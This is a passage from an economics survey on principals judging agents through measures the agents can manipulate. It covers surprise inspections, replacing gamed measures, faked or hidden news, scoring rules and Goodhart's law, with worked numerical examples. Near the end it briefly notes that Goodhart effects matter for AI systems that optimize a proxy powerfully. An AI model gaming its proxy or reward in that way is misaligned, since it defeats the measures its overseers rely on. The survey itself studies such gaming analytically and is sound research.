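Ball and colleagues (2023) find a different dividing line in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, which models a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The principal fires the agent if an inspection catches him shirking. Periodic inspections are best if the agent's work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns.

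These results support surprise inspections in the stopping game only indirectly, because the regulator wants the effort for its own sake. A principal who only wants to learn the agent's fixed type has no reason to pay for inspections that keep the agent working.

### Replacing a measure before agents learn to game it

The agents in these models already know how to manipulate the evidence, but in practice they may have to learn how. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) describes how US job training centers learned to improve their figures by timing their trainees' graduation dates. The Department of Labor responded by repeatedly changing the rules on when it recorded a trainee's employment status.

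In one model, a firm wants a worker to do two tasks. One task affects its performance measure more than the other, but at first neither side knows which. If the worker skips a task and the firm doesn't notice, he learns that the task he did affects the measure more. Suppose he has a 60 percent chance of escaping detection when he skips the task that affects the measure less, and no chance when he skips the other. If he picks a task to skip at random, his first attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time. After a success he knows which task to skip, so each later attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time. The chance to learn this gives him an extra reason to try.

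The firm can pay to replace the measure with one that may be more sensitive to the other task, making the worker's knowledge of the old measure useless. Li and colleagues find that the best policy depends on how much both sides value the future. If they value it enough, the threat of ending the relationship keeps the worker doing both tasks, and the firm never needs to replace the measure. If they value it very little, nothing will make him do both. Between these extremes, if replacement isn't too expensive, the firm should replace the measure with the same probability at the end of every period.

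The firm could best stop the worker from experimenting today by making replacement likely soon and unlikely later. But he would then have more reason to experiment later, because he would expect a new measure to last. Since the firm faces this problem in every period, it does best to keep the probability of replacement constant. It replaces measures that nobody has gamed yet, so that trying to game them isn't worthwhile.

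If workers learn a measure's weaknesses mostly by using it, random replacement loses this advantage. Li and colleagues show, for a simpler class of contracts, that the firm may then do best to keep a measure for a fixed number of periods and replace it once the worker has probably learned to game it. The Department of Labor's changes fit this case better, because they followed evidence of gaming.

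When output is the only usable measure, it may help the firm to tell the worker which task matters most, because he then no longer needs to shirk to find out. But once he knows, the firm may be able to make him do only that task. For some intermediate levels of patience, the firm should therefore reveal the information at a random time, even though its performance will fall afterwards.

### Choosing a design

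The designs make different demands on the principal.

| Design | What she must control | What she must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for passes or fails during probation | The kind of evidence and how intensively she looks for it | The cost of imitation, and what a job and a dismissal are worth to the agent | She tests too hard and bad agents imitate |
| Random approval with a raised standard | The approval chance for every reported quality | The cost of falsifying each quality, and how common each quality is | Bad agents can falsify more cheaply than she thinks |
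| Surprise inspections | Dates that the agent can't predict | The cost of effort and how fast quality changes | Dates leak, or she skips inspections to save money |
| Scheduled reviews | Dates that she will keep to | The same, and how much the information is worth to her | Agents prepare for the date and slacken afterwards |
| Replacing measures | A supply of measures with different weaknesses | The cost of replacement and how agents learn | The new measure has the same weakness as the old one |

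For a probation test, overestimating the cost of imitation is much worse than underestimating it. An employer who thinks imitation costs 10 percent less than it does tests about 10 percent more slowly than she could. If she thinks it costs 10 percent more than it does, she exceeds the budget, and bad agents start to imitate good ones. She then hires the bad agents who pass, since she believes that only good agents can pass. She should therefore base the rates on the lowest cost of imitation she considers plausible.

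## When the case needs a different model

The stopping game assumes that a good agent makes no choices, a bad agent can copy him exactly, and the principal can only stop or wait. It also assumes that she learns from a measure that moves a little at every moment, and that she earns nothing from the measure itself. When a real case breaks one of these assumptions, some of the advice in earlier sections changes and some reverses.

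### Does the good agent push the measure too?

A firm considering entering a market can learn about demand from the incumbent's price. The incumbent can hold this price down by producing more than it otherwise would, which economists call limit pricing. In Cetemen and Margaria's leading example, the incumbent wants demand to look weak whether it is weak or strong, so both types manipulate the price. The entrant can also end the game in two ways, by entering or by investing elsewhere. The incumbent with strong demand corresponds to the bad agent, because it is the one the entrant wants to act against, and p is the probability that demand is strong.

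In their numerical example, the expected price is D × (1 − q/20), where q is output and D is 100 if demand is strong and 70 if it is weak. Production costs 5q² and the noise σ is 4. If neither type cared about entry, the strong-demand incumbent would produce 5 and the weak-demand one about 4.1, at prices of 75 and 55.6. To deter entry, each type instead chooses the output that maximizes

profit + (G/σ) × (its own expected price/σ) × z, where z = p(1 − p)U′/r

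G is the gap that the entrant expects between the two types' prices, U is the incumbent's value at belief p, and r is its discount rate. Since the incumbent loses when the entrant becomes more optimistic, z is negative and a lower price raises the second term. The values of the strong (S) and weak (W) types satisfy

U_S″ = −2U_S′/p + 2r(U_S − profit_S)/v²

U_W″ = 2U_W′/(1 − p) + 2r(U_W − profit_W)/v²

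where v = p(1 − p)G/σ is the volatility of the entrant's belief. G, which depends on both types' outputs, links the two equations.

The entrant needs two cutoffs. In the example, it gains 60 by entering when demand is strong, loses 0.9 by entering when demand is weak, and gets 20 by investing elsewhere. If it expected to learn nothing more, it would enter whenever p was above 0.34. If both types produce 7 units and the entrant's discount rate is 1.5, as in the example, it does best to enter when p reaches 0.71, give up when p falls to 0.09, and wait in between. An employer who must eventually confirm or dismiss someone also needs two cutoffs.

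Cetemen and Margaria also show that if both types of incumbent ignore the threat of entry, the entrant expects no trend in the price. An antitrust authority could therefore treat a systematic trend as a sign of manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, the price tends to fall as entry becomes more likely, which resembles what researchers observed in the 1990s and 2000s when Southwest Airlines threatened to enter a route. But the price would also show no trend if an incumbent always produced at capacity, so the authority would miss the most determined manipulators.

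### Can a bad agent copy a good one exactly?

Cetemen and Margaria solve the game for very patient players. Their results differ sharply from those of Ekmekci and colleagues, who find that the principal is left with nothing useful when the players are patient.

| Who becomes very patient | What both types produce | What the entrant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incumbent | As much as they can | It keeps learning from the remaining price gap |
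| Only the entrant | What they would produce without a threat of entry | It acts only when almost certain |
| Both, at comparable rates | As much as they can | It acts only when almost certain, and its payoff approaches the full-information value |

If only the entrant becomes patient, the incumbent would have to hold the price down too long for it to be worthwhile. If both become patient, the incumbent is willing to hold the price down, but its capacity limits how far the price can fall. With a capacity of 7, the strong-demand incumbent can lower its price only to 65. The weak-demand incumbent also expands, to defend its lower price, and charges 45.5. The gap between the two prices is 19.5, almost exactly what it would have been without manipulation.

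The capacity limit is part of the reason, along with the good type's freedom to respond. With a capacity of 7, the strong-demand incumbent couldn't have matched the weak one's 55.6 even if the weak one had done nothing, because matching it would take an output of about 8.9. Cetemen and Margaria assume limits of this kind, which they say rule out the extreme ratchet effect of the 2022 model. A principal who faces patient agents should therefore ask how far a bad agent could push the measure, regardless of expense. If he would still fall short of a good agent, she benefits from the agents' patience.

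More precision then helps her as well. In this model, greater patience on both sides has the same effect as less noise, so the entrant's payoff also approaches the full-information value as the noise vanishes. In the stopping game, by contrast, a very precise measure can become worthless.

How heavy manipulation affects the evidence depends on the limit. If both types produce 6, the prices are 70 and 49, and the gap of 21 lets the entrant learn about 17 percent faster than it would without manipulation. If both produce 8, the gap is 18 and the entrant learns about 14 percent more slowly. Cetemen and Margaria quote an account of a more drastic response from the 1980s, when Procter & Gamble test-marketed a bleach in Portland, Maine, and Clorox reportedly gave every household in the city a free gallon of its bleach.

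### Does extra effort widen the gap?

Cetemen and Margaria's second application concerns a worker who wants a promotion. The employer sees a noisy count of customer complaints. Effort reduces complaints, and a capable worker's effort reduces them more. The employer wants to promote only a capable worker, and the worker earns performance pay while he waits.

Suppose a unit of effort prevents two complaints if the worker is capable and one if he isn't. He earns 1 for each complaint prevented, and an effort of e costs him e²/2. If he cared only about his pay, a capable worker would choose an effort of 2 and prevent four complaints, while a less capable one would choose 1 and prevent one, a gap of 3. If promotion matters so much that both work at the maximum effort of 3.5, they prevent 7 and 3.5, and the gap widens to 3.5. The employer then learns which type he is about 36 percent faster, even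 though both types are working harder to impress her.

Because waiting has become more informative, she sets a higher standard. Suppose she gains 1 from promoting a capable worker and loses 1 from promoting a less capable one, with σ = 3, a discount rate of 0.5 and even odds at the start. If the worker cared only about his pay, she would promote him once she was 72 percent sure he was capable. With maximum effort, she waits until she is 75 percent sure. A capable worker is eventually promoted in both cases, but a less capable worker's chance falls from 38 to 33 percent. A patient worker who doesn't yet know his own ability would therefore do better if he could commit to ordinary effort. Easing off in secret wouldn't work, because the employer would take the extra complaints as evidence that he is less capable.

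This result requires the maximum effort to be high enough. In the example it must exceed 3, the sum of the two ordinary effort levels. If it were 2.5, the gap would shrink to 2.5 and the employer would learn more slowly. (The May 2024 version of the paper appears to print this inequality the wrong way round, since the explanation that accompanies it requires the record to become more informative.)

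A principal should find out whether effort aimed at her measure raises good agents' performance more than bad agents' before she discourages that effort. If the effort helps good agents more, she can let both types compete for her approval.

### Does the effort earn the principal money?

In *A controller-stopper-game with hidden controller type* (Bodnariu and Lindensjö, 2023), the owner keeps the income that she uses to judge her manager, unlike the principal in the stopping game. An effective manager chooses between low and high effort, and high effort earns her more but reduces his own payoff. An ineffective manager draws the same salary but has no such choice and can't raise income.

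Bodnariu and Lindensjö find an equilibrium with two thresholds for p, under certain restrictions on the parameters. While the owner trusts the manager, an effective manager makes a low effort. Once p rises past the lower threshold, he works hard to keep his job. If p still reaches the higher threshold, the owner dismisses him.

This resembles the surge in the stopping game but has the opposite effect on the evidence. Suppose the salary is 0.5 per unit of time, an effective manager brings in 1 with low effort and 1.5 with high effort, and an ineffective one brings in nothing. High effort widens the gap between the two types from 1 to 1.5, so evidence accumulates 2.25 times as fast just when the owner is deciding whether to stop. It also makes the manager worth keeping at higher levels of suspicion, because the owner's expected income covers the salary up to p = 0.67, rather than p = 0.5 with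 low effort.

If the owner expects hard work, her belief responds more strongly to income, which gives an effective manager more reason to work hard. In the stopping game, by contrast, the incentive to mimic weakens when she expects more mimicking.

Both sides would gain if an effective manager could prove that he is effective, even though he would then have no reason to exert high effort again. He should therefore welcome a check of his past record. An owner in this position should also tell the manager when she has doubts, because he can't respond to a danger he doesn't know about.

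The model no longer fits if an ineffective manager can inflate the reported income, for example by booking next quarter's sales early. The owner should then separate the income she has received from the figures he reports, and treat the reported figures as the performance measure he can manipulate in the stopping game.

### Could one event settle the question?

Some relationships depend on a single piece of news, such as a working prototype. Boleslavsky (2023), in *Waiting For Fake News*, studies a principal who waits for such news while an agent may be able to fabricate it. He suggests that the model of Ekmekci and colleagues suits an established firm, whose operations produce a steady stream of figures and whose managers have learned its prospects. His own model is for a firm that is just starting and still needs a breakthrough, so the founder knows no more about the product's value than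 the investor does. The founder privately knows only whether he can fake the news.

This example fits the model. Backing the product pays each side 1 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The investor can put her money elsewhere and get 0.6, which leaves the founder with 0.4. Without news, she would therefore prefer to leave and he would prefer her to stay. Real news shows for certain whether the product works, and it arrives at rate 1/(1 + t), which falls over time t. Both sides discount at a rate of 0.1. If nobody could fake news, the investor would wait 2.33 units of time and leave if none had come.

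A founder who can fake would also like to wait, because real news is valuable to him too. But if the investor plans to leave at 2.33, he has to fake good news just before then. She would expect this and ignore any last-minute good news, so he would fake a little earlier, and she would become suspicious a little earlier. In equilibrium, this pushes the start of faking back to a date Boleslavsky calls a soft deadline. The founder never fakes before that date, and the investor trusts all news until then. Afterward, he fakes and she leaves, each at a random time. The original date remains a hard deadline, by which a founder who can fake will have done so.

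If 20 percent of founders can fake, the soft deadline is at about 1.0. Good news that arrives just after it still implies a 69 percent chance that the product works, so the investor acts on it. But searching past the soft deadline gives her the same payoff as leaving at that point.

Boleslavsky considers three ways to remove the founder's reason to hurry. The investor can commit to act on any good news up to the hard deadline, as though all of it were real. The founder then fakes only at the last moment, which leaves the most time for real news. The investor can also hand the decision to the founder, or to an intermediary whose interests lie between theirs. The table shows the first two remedies in the example, with the investor's gain over the 0.6 she could have had immediately.

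| Share of founders who can fake | Soft deadline | Gain without a remedy | Gain if she commits to trust good news | Gain if the founder decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.028 | 0.053 | 0.045 |

Without any risk of fakes, she would gain 0.065. A promise to trust the news recovers much of the loss in both rows, while handing over the decision is worthwhile only if fakers are common. The remedy is specific to this setting, where faking early destroys real information that both sides want. If the founder knew from the start that the product was worthless, he would have no reason to wait for real news, and a promise to believe him would encourage him to cheat.

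The intermediary helps because he disagrees less with the founder, which moves the soft deadline later. In Boleslavsky's example, a grand jury decides whether to indict a suspect. The jury cares less than the prosecutor about the cost of a trial, so the police have less reason to fabricate evidence.

### Can the agent hide bad news?

*A dynamic model of censorship* (Sun, 2024) covers the case in which the agent suppresses bad news instead of inventing good news. A seller might bury a bad review, or a division manager might alter the accounts before they reach headquarters. A good agent occasionally has a success, which everyone sees and which proves he is good. Bad news arrives more often if the agent is bad, and the agent can pay a fixed cost to hide each piece. The evaluator decides when to dismiss the agent.

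If only bad agents produce bad news, a single piece of it destroys the agent's reputation. He pays to hide it as long as his reputation is worth more than the cost, so he hides all bad news while his reputation is good and none once it has fallen below a certain level. An evaluator who relies on reported incidents should therefore be most doubtful about a clean record when she thinks well of the agent. In the stopping game, by contrast, manipulation peaks at the cutoff.

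Hiding bad news doesn't change her dismissal cutoff. Close to the cutoff, visible bad news would only lead her to dismiss the agent, which she could do now for about the same payoff. Her one reason to wait is the chance of a success, which nobody can fake or hide. Let h be the flow value of a good agent, m that of a replacement, g the rate of successes and r the discount rate. The cutoff is then

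1 − p\* = rm/(rh + g(h − m))

With h = 2, m = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the principal dismisses the agent when p reaches 6/7 (about 0.86), whether or not he can hide anything.

When there is no news, the principal reaches her stopping point sooner if she expects the agent to hide bad news. Suppose a bad agent generates bad news at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time. If he can't hide it, the lack of success suggests that he is bad, but the lack of bad news suggests that he is good, so the log-odds that he is bad rise by only 0.1 per unit of time. If she expects him to hide everything, the lack of bad news tells her nothing and the log-odds rise by 0.5. Starting from even odds, after three units of time with no news, the probability p that he is bad is 0.57 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. The faster rise hurts a good agent, who can't prove that he hid nothing. It can also hurt a bad agent,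 who would sometimes be better off if he could commit to hiding nothing.

The result can reverse if good agents have some bad news too. A good agent expects a success that will secure his job, and he expects to have less bad news to hide before then, so he is willing to keep hiding it at reputations where a bad agent has stopped. In that range, any bad news the evaluator sees must come from a bad agent. If good agents generate bad news at a rate of 0.2 in the example, a visible piece raises p from 0.5 to 1 in this range, instead of the usual 0.67. A quiet record also counts less heavily against the agent, with the log-odds rising by 0.1 instead of 0.3. The evaluator and both types of agent may gain.

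Sun applies this to European rules that let people have search results about themselves removed. Removing conclusive information, such as a criminal record, may harm the public, but removing inconclusive information may help both the public and the person concerned. The argument depends on good agents being more willing than bad agents to pay for concealment, and on successes arriving faster than a bad agent's bad news. It does not support free concealment, because good and bad agents would both hide everything.

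If the agent can improve quality, the cost of hiding bad news also affects whether it does. *Censorship and Reputation* (Hauser, 2023) studies a firm that can both invest in quality and hide bad news. When hiding is cheap, the firm never invests. When hiding is moderately expensive, there are equilibria in which quality stays high. A principal who can't prevent concealment altogether may therefore still gain a lot by raising its cost.

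### Can the principal see the manipulation?

Everything so far assumes that the agent manipulates in secret. Boleslavsky points out that if the investor in his model could see a fabrication, the founder would never attempt one. But an agent can also influence evidence openly, for example by choosing easy assignments or deciding which tests to run.

Kuvalekar and Lipnowski (2020) study a worker who may lose his job when neither he nor the firm knows whether they are a good match. As Sun describes the model, the firm observes the worker's actions, which control what both sides learn. The worker has no private information, and the firm doesn't have to guess how much of his performance is genuine. An employer should look at what the worker's choice of tasks allows her to learn. If he avoids tasks that would show whether the match is good, she can assign them.

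Boleslavsky also classifies the model in Aghion and Jackson (2016) as a stopping problem in which the principal can observe the manipulation. The mimicking intensity and the cutoff from the earlier sections don't apply to either model, because they depend on the principal having to guess what the agent did.

In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) let the agent design the tests. For example, a drug company decides which trials to run while a regulator decides when to act. The company can commit to the design of the current trial but not to later ones. It doesn't falsify results, and it can influence the regulator through its choice of tests without penalty. The company benefits from spreading trials out over time, and it can benefit more by handing them to a third party, since this commits it to future testing. Because the company gets that extra benefit,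 a regulator shouldn't assume that an outside tester is there for her sake. She should look at the schedule of trials as well as their results, and ask what she would know by now if the company had tested sooner.

If the agent can commit to a complete plan, he may not distort the evidence. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2025) considers a sender who can blur a signal over time and choose when to stop providing it, at a cost that grows with time. The sender does best to keep the signal fully informative and to persuade only by choosing when to stop. The receiver can therefore take the data at face value, but she should consider why the sender stopped when he did.

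### Does she have evidence that he can't influence?

An audit, a court case or a competitor's results may give the principal evidence that the agent can't manipulate. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) takes the model of a monopolist who fights early entrants to build a reputation, and adds a noisy public signal of the monopolist's type in every period. In a 20-period numerical example, the signals make the monopolist no better off, and it needs at least as good a reputation to keep entrants out as it would without them. The signals weaken its incentive to build a reputation, especially early on, when many later signals could undo that reputation.

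Very noisy signals are an exception. They reveal little about the monopolist's type but still move beliefs at random, which can help the monopolist at some beliefs and times. A principal who adds an independent source should therefore make sure it is reasonably informative. The example doesn't measure how much such a source would reduce mimicking in the stopping game, where the agent's own performance is noisy too.

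### Matching a case to a model

A real case can have several of these features at once, and no model here covers every combination. The principal should then choose a model based on the feature that most affects her decision.

| Feature of the case | Model | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Only bad agents manipulate, in secret, and they can match good ones | Ekmekci and colleagues | Stop earlier than with an honest measure, and be wary of added precision |
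| Both types push the measure, and bad agents can't fully match good ones | Cetemen and Margaria | Patience and precision help, and effort may widen the gap |
| Good agents' effort earns the principal money, and bad ones can't fake it | Bodnariu and Lindensjö | Let the agent know about doubts, and treat a late improvement as real |
| One breakthrough would settle the matter, and the agent is as uncertain as the principal | Boleslavsky | Consider a promise to act on good news up to a fixed date |
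| The agent can hide bad news at a cost | Sun | Distrust clean records at good reputations, and check whether good agents have bad news too |
| The agent can hide bad news and also improve quality | Hauser | Make hiding more expensive |
| The principal sees the agent's actions, and neither side knows the type | Kuvalekar and Lipnowski | Watch which tasks he chooses |
| The agent openly designs the tests | *Persuading the Principal to Wait* | Examine the timing of tests as well as the results |
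| Public news arrives that the agent can't influence | *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* | Expect less reputation-building if the news is informative |

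## How the results relate to Goodhart's law

Many economists who study manipulated measures connect their work to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose spending has always risen and fallen with the money supply. If a central bank starts steering the money supply to control spending, banks and their customers may find other ways to lend and pay, and the pattern may disappear. Frankel and Kartik apply Goodhart's sentence to data about individuals, where the "control purposes" are the decisions based on the data.

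The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997, which is that a measure is no longer a good one once people treat it as a target. This version covers exam results and hospital ratings as well as economic statistics. Campbell's law is a similar idea that is even closer to the stopping game. It holds that the more heavily decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law arguably came first.

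None of these statements specifies what kind of harm the decision maker suffers, and there are at least three.

### Three different harms

A decision maker who takes the figures at face value can be fooled, as IRL's investors were if the SEC's allegations are correct.

The principal can also understand the manipulation and still learn little from the performance measure. If she knows that bad agents inflate their figures until they look almost like good agents, she won't draw false conclusions from strong figures, but she can infer little from them about whether an agent is good.

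A measure can divert effort from work that matters more. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem for jobs in which the employer can measure only some tasks. If an employer pays a teacher for test scores, he may spend less time on everything the test leaves out. Even if the scores are accurate and the employer knows exactly what he is doing, she may do better to pay him a fixed salary.

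The remedies also differ. A principal who is fooled needs to learn how much manipulation to expect. If the principal learns little from the measure, he has to change what agents gain or lose by manipulating it. If employees neglect unmeasured work, he may have to make their incentives weaker or less predictable. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how random reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort when a job has several tasks.

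In the stopping game, mimicking harms the principal only because she learns little from the agent's performance. She always correctly anticipates how much the agent mimics, so she isn't fooled. Mimicking also doesn't divert the agent's effort from anything else she cares about. A real founder who spends his time and his company's money on promotions may well neglect the product, but in the model the bad startup is hopeless whatever the founder does, and the good one performs well without the founder making any choices.

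### What a naive principal would believe

We can see the difference between being fooled and learning little by putting a naive principal into the same game. Recall from Ekmekci and colleagues that if she expects a mimicking intensity of a and a bad agent chooses ã, her log-odds that he is bad drift at the rate

ψ²(1 − a) × [1 − ã − ½(1 − a)]

In the running example ψ is 1.5, and a bad agent mimics at an intensity of 0.83 when her belief is at the cutoff. The table shows what the equation gives for these values. The last column gives the result of following the average change from p = 0.563 for one unit of time, with the intensity held fixed.

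| What she expects | What a bad agent does | Average change in log-odds | Belief after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mimicking | No mimicking | +1.125 | 0.80 |
| Intensity of 0.83 | Intensity of 0.83 | +0.03 | 0.57 |
| No mimicking | Intensity of 0.83 | −0.74 | 0.38 |

The naive principal in the last row grows more confident that a bad agent is good. The principal in the middle row still moves towards the truth, but very slowly.

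A principal's beliefs can move in the wrong direction even if she expects some mimicking. The expression in square brackets is negative whenever ã is above ½(1 + a), that is, when the actual intensity is more than halfway from what she expects to full mimicking. If bad agents mimic at 0.83 and she expects 0.5, her log-odds fall by about 0.09 per unit of time. She has to expect at least 0.66 to keep her beliefs from drifting away from the truth.

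Expecting too much mimicking is a safer mistake. If she expects 0.95 instead of 0.83, her suspicion of a bad agent still grows, but about half as fast as it would if she were right. Her suspicion of a good agent falls whatever intensity she expects. For a given ã, the equation implies that her suspicion of a bad agent grows fastest when a equals ã. A principal who is unsure how much manipulation to expect should therefore choose a figure at the high end of the plausible range.

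The table overstates how well the naive principal does, because a bad agent who knew that she was naive would not stop at 0.83. In equilibrium, the principal's suspicion of strong figures limits how much he gains by producing them. Without that limit, he would mimic fully wherever mimicking benefited him at all. If she uses the cutoff of 0.674 that suits an honest measure, solving his problem with the example's values shows that he would mimic fully whenever p was between about 0.34 and 0.82.

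When p, the principal's belief that the agent is bad, is above 0.34, good and bad agents perform alike, and on average she grows surer that each of them is good. When p falls below 0.34, a bad agent relaxes and her suspicion builds up again. Her belief about a bad agent therefore hovers around 0.34, well short of the cutoff. From there, p takes about four units of time on average to reach the cutoff through a run of bad luck, and it may fall again before she gets a chance to stop.

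The next table compares the value of her position at even odds, in the same units as before. The naive principal's figures come from the strategy just described.

| | What she expects to earn | What she earns |
|---|---|---|
| Honest measure | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Manipulated measure, and she allows for it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Manipulated measure, and she is naive | 0.20 | 0.03 |

In this example, the investor loses 0.12 because she learns little and another 0.05 because she is fooled. Training investors to be skeptical would therefore recover less than a third of their loss from manipulation.

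The naive principal could discover that her assumptions are wrong by comparing the average performance she expects with the average in her records. Among agents she considers equally likely to be good or bad, she expects an average of 0.5μ because she thinks the bad ones deliver nothing, but both types would deliver μ on average. After correcting her assumptions, she would still have to work out how agents would respond to the new ones.

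### When agents differ in gaming ability

In the stopping game, every bad agent can manipulate equally well, and no good agent manipulates. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study agents who differ in both their natural action and their gaming ability. An agent's natural action is what he would do if nobody were judging him, and his gaming ability determines how easily he can push his action above that level. An observer who sees a high action can't tell whether the agent's natural action is high or he is merely good at gaming.

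As the stakes rise, agents put more effort into gaming the measure, and differences in gaming ability explain more of the variation in their actions. The observer therefore learns more about who is good at gaming and less about natural actions. For example, a student's score may depend more on access to coaching when an exam is very important than when it is minor.

Stakes have a similar effect in the stopping game, where how much a bad agent mimics depends only on the ratio of u to c. If a founder's benefit from staying funded doubled from 1 to 2 while c stayed at 1, he would mimic as much as if c had halved. His peak intensity would rise from 0.83 to 0.997.

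Frankel and Kartik also find that when more observers can see an agent's actions, the existing observers may learn less from them. For example, if an investor who has been getting useful subscriber counts encourages the founder to publish them, the counts may become less informative to the investor, because the founder then has customers, lenders and future investors to impress as well.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the observer sees the action without noise, and the muddle comes entirely from differences in gaming ability. If everyone had the same ability, she could subtract the inflation, as employers do in Holmström's model. In the stopping game, by contrast, a bad agent relies on noise to hide the part of the performance gap that he does not close.

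### Reacting less than the data deserve

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik ask how a decision maker should use such data. One of their examples is an online store that wants to rank sellers by η, the average rating that genuine customers would give. It sees only the published rating,

x = η + mβγ

where γ is the seller's readiness to buy fake reviews, m is how easily sellers can manipulate ratings, and β is the weight that the store gives to the rating. The store assigns each seller a rank of βx plus a constant and wants it to be as close to η as possible. A larger β makes better use of the rating but also gives sellers more reason to fake it.

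Suppose that η and γ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m is 1. A store that studied ratings before they affected the ranking would find that x equals η and would choose a weight of 1. Once sellers responded, the store would find that a lower weight fit the data better, and it might keep adjusting until the weight it used was the one that best fit the data. The table gives the weights that Frankel and Kartik report and the average squared errors that follow from their formulas, with each constant set to remove the average inflation.

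| Rule | Weight β | Error from muddled data | Error from using the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rating | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commit to a weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Adjust until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Assume no manipulation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A naive store does no better than one that ignores ratings. The store that keeps adjusting does much better, but it can improve further by committing to a weight of 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 does almost no harm in itself, and it immediately improves the data by reducing sellers' incentive to cheat.

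The store then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though sellers fake less at that weight, which would justify raising it to 0.74. If the store does raise it, sellers will come to expect this and go back to faking more.

The store has to make only a moderate adjustment. Frankel and Kartik show that when η and γ are uncorrelated, the best committed weight is at least about 79 percent of the weight at which repeated adjustment settles, however easy manipulation becomes. Both weights approach zero as manipulation becomes very easy.

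Their advice applies to a decision maker with market power. A bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to competitors that used it fully, so the weight of 0.68 is a better prediction for a competitive market. The advice can reverse if gaming ability is itself valuable, as it may be to a college that wants students who are good at preparing for tests. In the numerical example, if gaming ability made up more than about 38 percent of what the decision maker cared about, she should give the data more weight than repeated adjustment would lead to. The same may be true if she benefits directly from higher actions, as an employer does when the action is useful output.

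### Letting someone else compute the score

A decision maker who can't trust herself to underuse data may be able to avoid seeing it. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies an intermediary that combines several manipulable features into one score, as the company behind the FICO credit score does for American lenders. The intermediary commits to a formula, and the lender, who sees only the score, makes whatever decision seems best.

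Ball presents manipulation of this kind as an example of Goodhart's law. Consumers can spread their spending over more credit cards to lower the share of their credit limit that they use, without becoming less likely to default. Each borrower distorts a feature in proportion to its weight and to his ability to distort it. As in *Muddled Information*, the damage comes from differences in that ability among borrowers.

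Suppose a lender wants to predict a borrower's quality, which has a variance of 1. Undistorted card use would reveal quality exactly, but borrowers' ability to distort their card use has a variance of 2. Borrowers can't distort the length of their credit history, but it measures quality with an error variance of 1. The following table applies Ball's model to these invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Weight on card use | Weight on credit history | Average squared error |
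|---|---|---|---|
| The lender sees both features | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| The lender sees only a score | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.236 |
| The lender commits to a decision rule | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.230 |

The score gives card use less weight than the lender would, to discourage distortion, and gives credit history more weight, so that the score remains correct on average. If the lender could see the two features separately, she would rely more on card use, borrowers would expect this, and the improvement would disappear. A lender who can commit to a decision rule in advance does better still, because she can react less to both features. Ball proves that distortion loses less information when the lender sees only the score than when she sees both features, and loses the least when she can commit to a rule.

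A startup investor could use the same idea by having an outside analyst combine downloads and retention into one figure, with extra weight on retention, and agreeing never to look at the components. Ball also reports a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, in which a decision rule designed to account for manipulation outperformed one trained without accounting for it.

### Underreacting in the stopping game

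The principal in the stopping game can underreact by promising to tolerate more suspicion before she stops. A bad agent adjusts his mimicking to the cutoff he expects, so he would then wait longer before starting to mimic.

The effect in the running example follows from Ekmekci and colleagues' equations. If the principal starts at even odds and can commit to any single cutoff, her best choice is about 0.72 instead of 0.563. At even odds, a bad agent would then mimic at an intensity of about 0.28 instead of 0.64, so the principal would learn about four times as fast. The value of her position would rise from 0.081 to 0.093.

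The gain is about 14 percent, which is small because she has to keep many agents she would rather drop. Her peak problem also remains, since the agent still mimics at 0.83 when he reaches the new cutoff. Limiting herself to one chance to stop every two units of time would raise the value to 0.130, because it also lowers the peak. A promise about the cutoff is also hard to keep, because once bad agents believe it and mimic less at moderate beliefs, she would do better to stop before she reaches it.

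### Where the game fits among Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four types. They write partly for people who work on AI, where these effects matter more as systems optimize a proxy more powerfully, but the four types apply to any decision maker who relies on a proxy for what she wants.

| Type | How the measure fails | In the stopping game |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high readings also means choosing good luck | Present, but the principal allows for it |
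| Extremal | Extreme readings come from conditions in which the usual relationship no longer holds | Mostly absent, since a bad agent can at most match a good one |
| Causal | The decision maker's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal | Absent, since she only watches and stops |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals breaks the link | The main problem |

Manheim and Garrabrant say that noise makes the regressional type unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The stopping game shows how both can be true. Bayes' rule keeps the principal from being certain that a lucky agent is good, but she still can't tell which agents were lucky, so she will drop some good agents even if nobody manipulates anything.

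The extremal type matters more in real cases than in the model. When a company invents its sales, as Luckin Coffee did, past data may give an investor little idea of what the reported growth means. In the model, the investor never faces a performance level outside the range she understands.

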